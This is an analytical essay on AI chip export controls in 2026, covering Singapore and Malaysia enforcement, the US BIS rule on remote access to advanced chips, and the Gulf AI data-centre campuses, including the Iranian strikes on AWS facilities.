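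The fraud cases avoid this problem, and they have grown. Prosecutors charged three men in early 2025 and had added a fourth person and four companies by July 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). They allege that executives of the Aperia group told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, knowing this was false. In November prosecutors charged another executive and two more companies over 917 servers bought from Aperia, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. Suppliers ask about end users largely because of American law, so the charges still help to uphold the US controls.

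But much of the evidence is abroad. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The police also wanted information from Super Micro, an American company. They have repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for it since September 2025 but have received little help, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to charge Huang. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and are still investigating Megaspeed.

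### Malaysia

Malaysia hosts far more of the machines. In the first nine months of 2026, its government approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), more than a third of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Approval does not mean the money has been spent, and by November only 55 of 117 approved data centres were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

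Builders won a record RM18.2 billion in data-centre contracts in 2026. The investment figures probably overstate the gain to the whole economy, because so much of the money is spent on imported equipment. The bank CIMB estimated that its worst case, six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of ongoing construction, would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

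Malaysia first regulated exports of the chips. According to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a July 2025 directive required exporters to obtain a permit, under a clause that also requires 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that an unlisted item will be misused.

Malaysia required no import licence for chips that stayed in the country and did not make data centres disclose their customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A Chinese developer could therefore rent every chip in a Malaysian data centre without anyone breaking Malaysian law, although exporting even one without a permit was an offence. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, though that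 presumably includes a lot of online shopping and video. For a time, the American supplier Nvidia limited Chinese use of Malaysian data centres more strictly than Malaysia did, because it required its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their business.

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a duty to disclose chip imports and power use, which the government plans to write into law. He also said the government needed to know which operators and large cloud companies were involved in each site, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that he later clarified that the requirement would cover only GPUs (the chips used for AI) subject to US export controls. Operators could therefore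 leave out Chinese chips, so Malaysia would not get a full picture of the computing power on its territory. The requirement seems intended mainly to show the US government where American chips are.

Even that may be difficult. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post said that companies that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines, and that most operators have promised their clients confidentiality.

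Malaysian ministers usually treat compliance with US law as a condition of buying American chips. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip", Johari told reporters on 18 November, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. On this view, the operator accepts American rules by choosing American chips, and Malaysia gives up none of its authority. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that his deputy promised an "independent review" under Malaysian law of whether any chips had left the country. The separation between American rules and Malaysian authority is getting harder to maintain, because Malaysia's new trade agreement with the United States contains an article on alignment with American export controls.

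On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, since there was no credible evidence and no formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry announced that it was checking whether the company had re-exported chips, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). On 24 November, after Washington had blacklisted Speedmatrix and six related companies, the ministry said that data centres would be advised not to host or serve any of them. The advice may well have been prudent, but it followed an American decision, and Malaysian investigators had not announced any breach of Malaysian law.

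### Authority over the building

On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia could have collected this information itself by licensing imports or keeping a register of data-centre customers. But it had little reason to while it was attracting so much investment, and asking awkward questions might have driven investors to Thailand or Indonesia.

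With a complete register, Malaysia would have known who was training models in Johor, but it would have had only partial control over who could. Like any host state, it could stop a training run on its own, even one Washington was happy with, but it would find it much harder to protect a run Washington opposed. A Malaysian government willing to defy Washington could keep the existing chips working for a Chinese customer, but without new ones the data centre would be outdated within a few years.

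Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank count 12.3 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity in Malaysia with a secured electricity supply, and they expect American cloud companies that face restrictions at home to want some of it. Their demand should help Malaysia negotiate over taxes, power prices and jobs. But it will do little to protect Malaysia's freedom to host Chinese developers, because replacing Chinese customers with American ones makes the country more dependent on companies that must follow US government rules.

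Malaysia would probably need another chip supplier to gain more freedom. Johari told data-centre operators that the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips and that "other chips are fine". But Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* notes that Chinese chips remain inferior for developing the most advanced models. If China begins to export competitive chips in large numbers, Malaysia could host a training run that the United States opposes without risking its next generation of data centres, though it might then have to accept conditions from Beijing.

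## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, someone has generally had to obtain a US licence before a Chinese company can rent a large number of advanced American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security set this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once while the bureau takes public comments until 19 January 2027. The rule follows an executive order in using the term "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", but it covers the ordinary Nvidia chips that companies use to train models today.

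BIS wrote two main licence requirements into the rule, and a shipment can fall under both. One applies worldwide and depends on who will use the computing power. The other applies to a few named countries and depends on where the chips are going.

### A data centre in Sweden

Suppose a Swedish company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Stockholm. The supplier needs no licence merely to send them to Sweden, but it has to find out who will use them. The worldwide requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in a restricted country. If the Swedish company plans to rent 900 of the chips to Tencent, the sum is:

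900 × 15,832 = 14.2 million TPP

The supplier then needs a licence, which BIS grants or denies case by case. If Tencent wanted only 700 chips (11.1 million TPP), the supplier could ship them without a licence.

A year later, Tencent asks for another 200. The machines don't cross a border or change owner, but now the Swedish company itself needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips. This applies to whoever has the equipment, including a company that had no part in the original sale.

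Tencent could not avoid the rule by renting through a Dutch subsidiary, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed destinations besides Macau, including Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia. China is the obvious target, since few companies in the other countries could afford to rent on this scale.

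Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator has to add together the chips it rents to different customers. If the Swedish company rented 50 H100s to each of twenty unrelated Chinese firms, the total would be over the threshold, but each firm would be far below it.

### What 12 million TPP can train

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, to exceed the threshold. Five racks of 72 B200s each would exceed it.

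The training time is the same for either chip, because TPP already accounts for speed. The earlier estimate for 760 H100s assumed 16-bit numbers and chips running at 40% of their rated speed. Developers can train partly with 8-bit numbers, which at best halves the time if the chips stay equally busy.

| Size of run | 16-bit | 8-bit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

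A frontier training run needs far more chips than the threshold. Finishing 10^26 FLOP within six months would take about 16,000 H100s, twenty-one times the threshold. If BIS had wanted only to stop frontier training, it could have set the limit several times higher and spared many data centres the paperwork.

However, 758 H100s could train a smaller but still impressive model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same speed, 758 H100s could finish in about five months, not counting the experiments that came before the final training.

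BIS's stated concerns help explain the low threshold. The preamble refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and to uses such as cyber-espionage and weapons development. Someone using a finished model to look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks may need far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. A low limit also leaves customers less room to combine rentals that each fall below it. The rule is therefore closer to a general restriction on Chinese use of American chips abroad than to a limit on frontier training runs.

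The rule covers the rentals that newspapers reported in 2025. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta come to about 83 million TPP if the chips are B200s, nearly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's reservation in Japan is well over twenty times the threshold. But the rule also covers modest clusters. 758 H100s draw roughly half a megawatt, at about 0.7 kilowatts each, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice the computing power of those 758 chips each year without a licence.

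### Linked sites and indirect customers

To stop anyone from avoiding the threshold by renting, for example, 700 H100s in each of twenty places, BIS counts the combined computing power of "linked data centres". Sites are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one.

This makes it hard to avoid the rule by splitting up training, because twenty sites that could train one model together would almost certainly be linked. Running a finished model is easier to split up, since a developer could put a copy at each of twenty unconnected sites and have each serve its own customers. That would be less efficient, and BIS might still object if one operator owned all the sites, but the definition seems to leave some room for it.

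BIS also considers whom the data centre's customers serve. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, the requirement extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Providing models covers a lot of ordinary business. For example, a French AI company might run its own model in the Swedish data centre and sell access to a bank in Shanghai. The Swedish operator has no contract with the bank and may never have heard of it, but is now supposed to take it into account. It is hard to say how much of the French company's computing power would count towards the 12 million.

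### When a data centre won't name its customers

The worldwide requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Without a further rule, suppliers would have had a good reason not to ask questions.

BIS expects a supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence.

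Being unable to answer counts against a data centre as much as refusing to answer. This matters most for operators that rent out only space and power. They will probably have to rewrite their contracts to find out who uses the machines.

The presumption moves much of the enforcement from American officials to American suppliers. Nvidia or Dell can refuse to sell to a data centre in Johor until its owner provides a customer list. The list may be false, as the answers given to suppliers in the Singapore fraud cases allegedly were. A supplier that believes a convincing lie has still done what BIS asks, and the chips are exported anyway.

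BIS can also require a licence without proving what anyone knew. According to WilmerHale, it can tell an individual company that specified items need a licence when they go to a particular person or place. This lets BIS respond to intelligence about a single data centre without publishing a new rule.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

Online shops and video apps use the same kinds of chips to decide what to show people. BIS exempted computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", which it defines as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The supplier must report to BIS who the customer is, how much computing power is involved and what checks the supplier made.

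ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad under the exemption to choose the next video for a TikTok user, but not to train a chatbot or generate video. A system that ranks advertisements would qualify unless it also wrote them. This distinction is harder to enforce than to define, because a cluster can switch from ranking videos to training a language model with only a change of software. Power use and network traffic might give an outsider some hints of the switch, but BIS relies mainly on reports and customer checks.

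Katten points out that the document also contradicts itself. Under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the regulation exempts them. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Ninety days for existing customers

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies may continue for 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must hold a licence by then, as a pending application isn't enough.

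BIS does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though the term presumably means more than 12 million TPP. It also does not say which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing without a licence, only that the data centre would "face future export restrictions".

This vague threat probably reflects a gap in the legal argument. When a data centre takes on a new Chinese customer, BIS can argue that the use of the chips has changed and that this counts as a transfer. If the data centre keeps serving the same customer, the use has not changed, so BIS may have a weak case for punishing it. BIS can still make it very hard for the operator to buy its next generation of chips, and that threat is likely to deter most operators. A developer in the middle of a training run might prefer to finish by February and deal with the next run later.

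### Five countries and the Emirates

The other main requirement is that exporters need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for and whoever the customers are. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review.

BIS says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If Chinese customers moved to data centres in the Philippines, for example, Washington could extend the requirement there fairly quickly.

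Under this part, the supplier needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but it must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the products, their quantity and their TPP. A Microsoft data centre in Johor can receive chips on these terms, but a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for a licence. A Japanese or French company building there also has to wait, although its government is a US ally.

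The security argument for the difference is that Washington has direct authority over American companies. But a Japanese company with strict customer checks may be no more likely to lose its chips than an American one, and it still has to wait. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets, whether or not BIS intended that.

Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions in which every party is on a list of approved companies. BIS does not name the Emirates among its five diversion-risk countries. The US had already required licences for advanced chips going there in 2023, so the exception probably matters more than the requirement.

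The two main requirements combine as follows, if each data centre has 5,000 H100s:

| Owner and location | Use | US licence under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish company, Sweden | European customers | No |
| Swedish company, Sweden | 1,000 chips for Tencent | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| American company, Malaysia | American customers | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
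| American company, Malaysia | 1,000 chips for Tencent | Yes, because of the customer |
| American company, Texas | 1,000 chips for Tencent | No |

For the last row, National Law Review points out that the new rule does not reach chips installed in the United States, because they have never been exported. A Chinese developer could in principle rent chips in Texas, though it can no longer easily do so in Sweden. But the US government would have direct authority over the training run and could watch or stop it, so few Chinese companies are likely to see this as a solution.

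BIS also tightened its rules on chip manufacturing, to make it harder for Chinese companies to have chips they design made at foreign factories. Holland & Knight expects the tighter rules to immediately disrupt chip designers based in Israel, which is not on the list of countries whose designers can use the easier route to authorisation.

### How a rule about goods reaches a service

The Swedish company, its Chinese customer and the machines are all outside the United States. Washington claims authority over their contract because of the origin of the chips, and the argument for that claim has several steps.

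1. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under US export law, even if a factory in Taiwan made it. BIS kept the worldwide reach of that rule when it repealed the country caps, as Morrison Foerster notes.
2. The chip stays under US law once somebody builds it into a foreign server. Export law normally ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but BIS has ruled out that defence here if the seller knows of a prohibited use.
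3. A change in the use of the chip counts as a transfer within the foreign country, even if nobody moves it.
4. Providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies is a prohibited use, so the operator who begins doing so makes a transfer that needs a licence.

BIS licenses what happens to the chip and doesn't claim to license the rental itself, but the owner can hardly rent out computing power without using the chip. The customer's nationality determines whom the rule restricts, while US authority over a Swedish company comes only from the chip.

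The argument is strongest for new sales, where a buyer who dislikes the conditions can refuse the deal. It is weaker for chips already in data centres on 19 November. Their owners bought them when BIS's published advice was that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, so they can't be said to have accepted this condition at the time. An American official might answer that sales contracts usually require buyers to follow US export law as it changes. That is a reasonable answer to a company, but a less reasonable one to its government, which is not a party to those contracts.

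There is also doubt about whether American law gives BIS the power to make this rule. BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add the power to control access to items over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

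WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute, and doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS could reply that the bill would only have removed uncertainty, and that the rule regulates transfers of goods, which the 2018 act plainly allows. A court might accept this argument for a data centre that takes on a new Chinese customer, but less readily for one that carries on as before.

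But it may be a long time before a court hears the argument. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency rules, so a company might have to break the rule and raise the argument in its defence, and few companies that depend on Nvidia will be willing to do that.

### BIS's claim about earlier rentals

The preamble also says that some rentals were already illegal before the new rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Most of the industry took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would own or receive. BIS now says the phrase has always also covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of the computing power.

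The older 50% test is separate from the new 12 million TPP threshold, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose an Indonesian company imported 600 H100s in 2024, knowing that a Chinese developer would rent 400 of them. That is below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading the import needed a licence because the developer would use two-thirds of the capacity. If the company had imported 10,000 chips and rented 4,000 to the developer, the 50% test would not have applied, even though the developer had ten times as many chips.

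BIS's argument about purchases is stronger than the case against it. Buying chips on someone else's behalf is a familiar way to get around export controls, and "for" naturally describes it. BIS's reading of remote use is much harder to reconcile with its own advice that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the idea that the prohibition had always existed without anyone noticing.

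Nvidia used to require its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business. This gives BIS's position a little support, because the company may have thought that a majority Chinese user created a legal risk. But the limit may also have been a commercial or political precaution, and it applied to a partner's business, whereas BIS counts computing power in a data centre.

BIS says that companies that broke the 2023 requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but here a company would be confessing to something many lawyers had advised was legal. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. A company that BIS tried to punish would have a decent defence, since American courts expect agencies to give fair notice of what they forbid. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against two television networks because the broadcasting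 regulator had not given them that notice. Even if BIS prosecutes no one, its claim may still be useful to it, because it gives operators with large Chinese customers another reason to drop them.

### The American case and the replies

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole that let companies get around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. For training, this is hard to dispute. A developer that rents 20,000 chips for five months ends up with the same weights as one that owns them, so a control that covered only ownership was bound to be evaded.

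Renting does differ from owning in one respect that matters to Washington, because access to a chip in Johor can be ended overnight, while a chip in Shanghai is out of reach for good. This is an argument for supervising rentals instead of banning them, which the case-by-case licences allow. Direct sales of the best chips to China still face a presumption of denial, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had opened a narrower path in January for some less powerful chips. How strict the new rule is in practice depends largely on how many rental licences BIS grants, and for whom.

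The administration was divided over the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. In an interview on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said that remote access "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule was then one day old and existing services still had most of their 90 days left, so he must have been describing the law rather than current practice.

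China objected on 17 November. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American laws that govern conduct in other countries. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

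The charge is a fair description of the rule, which governs what a Malaysian company may do for a Chinese one with machines in Malaysia. Whether that is improper depends on how much weight one gives the chips' origin and on whether the host state objects.

Malaysia has not publicly objected. Its government told data centres on 18 November to follow the American rules, and a week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." He added that Western companies ran most of the big cloud data centres in Malaysia and used them mainly for their own needs. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

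Malaysia has been slow to comply. The trade minister planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained its requirements, Malaysiakini reports. By 24 November his ministry had issued no notice and had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. A bill to regulate data centres is due in parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, and may well come after the February deadline. When the minister complained to parliament about missing records, he assumed that Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

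The rule does not oblige Malaysia to enforce it, since the licence requirements fall on companies. But BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A host government that wants more chips therefore has to act as if it had a duty to enforce the rule.

Investors reacted before officials did. Shares in the Malaysian contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Edge Malaysia, though a one-day low mostly reflects alarm. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who says the risk is concentrated in AI facilities that use controlled American chips, especially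 those serving Chinese customers. He says conventional cloud data centres are less exposed. Tan wants a confidential reporting system so that the authorities can find the affected sites without exposing their customers' business.

Companies have until 19 January to ask BIS for changes. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues. BIS has not committed to a date for replying, and existing services need their licences less than a month after the comment deadline.

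## Training campuses in the Gulf and the companies that use them

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bargained for their access to American chips. President Trump visited both countries in May 2025, just as his administration was dropping the country caps on chip exports, and announced agreements to build some of the world's largest AI data centres there. Under these agreements the US government still decides where the chips go, but it does so by choosing partners and negotiating terms with each.

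According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes the investment as a commitment to match what gets built in the Emirates with AI infrastructure in the United States. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, who was promoting the deal, cites a figure of $1.4 trillion over ten years, which also covers energy and manufacturing.

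The security terms are vaguer. The US approved thousands of chips for the Emirates in November 2025 on condition that they go into a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint oversight, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). The ambassador confirmed the first delivery on 8 May 2026, a year after the agreement.

Saudi Arabia works through Humain, an AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain won approval for 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips during the crown prince's visit to Washington and expects to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. In a single cluster, 35,000 Blackwell chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks.

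### The list of approved companies

In July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case approval in the Emirates with a list, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies and companies that BIS has approved may now receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names eight approved American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The two Emirati companies are G42, which leads the country's main AI project, and Core42. Everyone else still needs a licence. Holland & Knight note that the November rule also contains this requirement.

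The approval for G42 and Core42 requires them to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. BIS doesn't explain in the preamble what would make an Emirati company American, but the appeal to Washington is fairly clear, since it could then regulate G42 by nationality without relying on the origin of the chips. However, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. If he kept control after the company moved its headquarters to the United States, it would have to obey both governments.

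Approval also does not override BIS's end-use controls. An approved company in Abu Dhabi that rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer would still need a licence under the November rule, whatever the Emirates had promised about China.

Mondaq found that in the July rule, BIS wrote the exemption into the regulation only for a less powerful class of chips. For the most powerful class, the companies relied on a statement in the preamble that BIS would not enforce the licence requirement against them. Exporters had relied on the same kind of promise since the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

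### Planned and built capacity

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres in the UAE. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Newspapers often confuse the two, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains the difference. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) gives the corresponding Saudi figures.

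| Project | Plan | Ordered or under way in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | 1,000 MW first phase, with 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Humain, all sites | 1,700 MW in 2027, 3,000 MW by 2030, over 6,000 MW by 2034 | Up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, with 14 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 360 MW first phase | 100 MW under construction, for use from late 2027 |

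The Emirates are further along. The builder, Khazna Data Centers, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and said in August that it would hand over capacity to customers in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National still described the first 200 megawatts as expected and the progress of the first phase as unclear.

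OpenAI could train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi using the first 200 megawatts, without waiting for the other 4.8 gigawatts. At the same ratio of chips to power as OpenAI's site in Abilene, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 Blackwell chips, with more than four times the computing power of the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, and one ten times larger in a little over four months.

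The gap between plans and orders is much wider in Saudi Arabia. Humain's 84-megawatt deal with Nvidia would supply about a twentieth of the capacity it wants in 2027, though it may also buy chips from other companies. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer has claimed 50 of the 84 megawatts. Nebius, a cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, on the Red Sea.

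Humain's borrowing suggests that the government is preparing for customers it does not yet have. In November the company signed loans worth up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the smaller loan pays for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and the larger one pays for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. This is a cautious way to build, because substations keep their value for decades and can serve any tenant, while chips lose value as soon as they arrive.

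It is also uncertain how much training will happen at these sites. Larry Ellison of Oracle has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and company to advanced models, and the ambassador talks about serving half the world's population from Abu Dhabi. Both are describing inference. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The New AI Corridor*, also expects the Gulf's near-term customers to be mostly governments and regional businesses, and a lot of the work to be inference. The same buildings could be used to train models, but that is not their sponsors' main selling point.

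### Who could stop a run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose OpenAI spends four months training a model at Stargate UAE. The Emirati government, the American government and the operator could each stop the run, but none of them could easily keep it going if the other two objected.

The Emirati government could intervene in training through the power supply, because state-backed companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together. It could also issue an order through its courts or police. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always fit American interests. An operator can limit what such an order yields by encrypting stored files and keeping the keys abroad. But the chips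 have to work with the weights during training, and a government that controls the building is more likely than anyone else to get at them.

The United States could end the run the same day by ordering the headquarters of OpenAI and Oracle to stop it, because both are American companies. It would not have to rely on its control over future chips, which works more slowly.

OpenAI and Oracle are also supposed to operate the cluster, which G42 is building, according to the partners' May 2025 announcement. As operators, they would decide who has an account, what software runs and where copies of the weights go. They could shut the system down from California, but they could not keep the power on or secure the building from there.

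BIS has repealed the US export control specific to the weights of closed models, along with the country caps. Unless the US and UAE governments have agreed otherwise in their security terms, OpenAI can largely decide whether to keep a copy of its best model in Abu Dhabi.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS warned customers that recovery would take a long time. Reuters found AWS services in the region still disrupted in September.

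Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or a power cut in one leaves the others running. This protects against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an attacker can hit several zones together. The strikes took two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages spread to banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of AWS's size.

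None of the three sites was a frontier training cluster, but the strikes changed the argument about building such clusters in the Gulf. Until then, Washington had mostly worried that chips or model weights would end up in China. Negotiators can reduce that risk by demanding inspections, guards and a break with Chinese suppliers. But Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the computers. Air defences and underground halls are expensive and may not withstand a long campaign of attacks with cheap drones.

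The United States wants American companies to run Stargate UAE so that China cannot use it, but their involvement may give Iran more reason to attack it. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence work. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war.

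The Emirates are now revising the plan. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection, and the rest of the 5 gigawatts to move to a network of sites around the country, some underground. Officials have considered putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Khazna says all its existing data centres kept running through the conflict. According to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the ambassador had already promised in May to "harden what needs hardening".

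Spreading data centers across several sites protects inference well, since each site can serve its own customers. Dispersal hurts training more, because training chips work best close together. Every extra site also needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. If the Emirates follow the revised plan, the later phases will probably be less useful for frontier training than the original campus would have been, and the first gigawatt will be both the best training site and the most attractive target for an attack.

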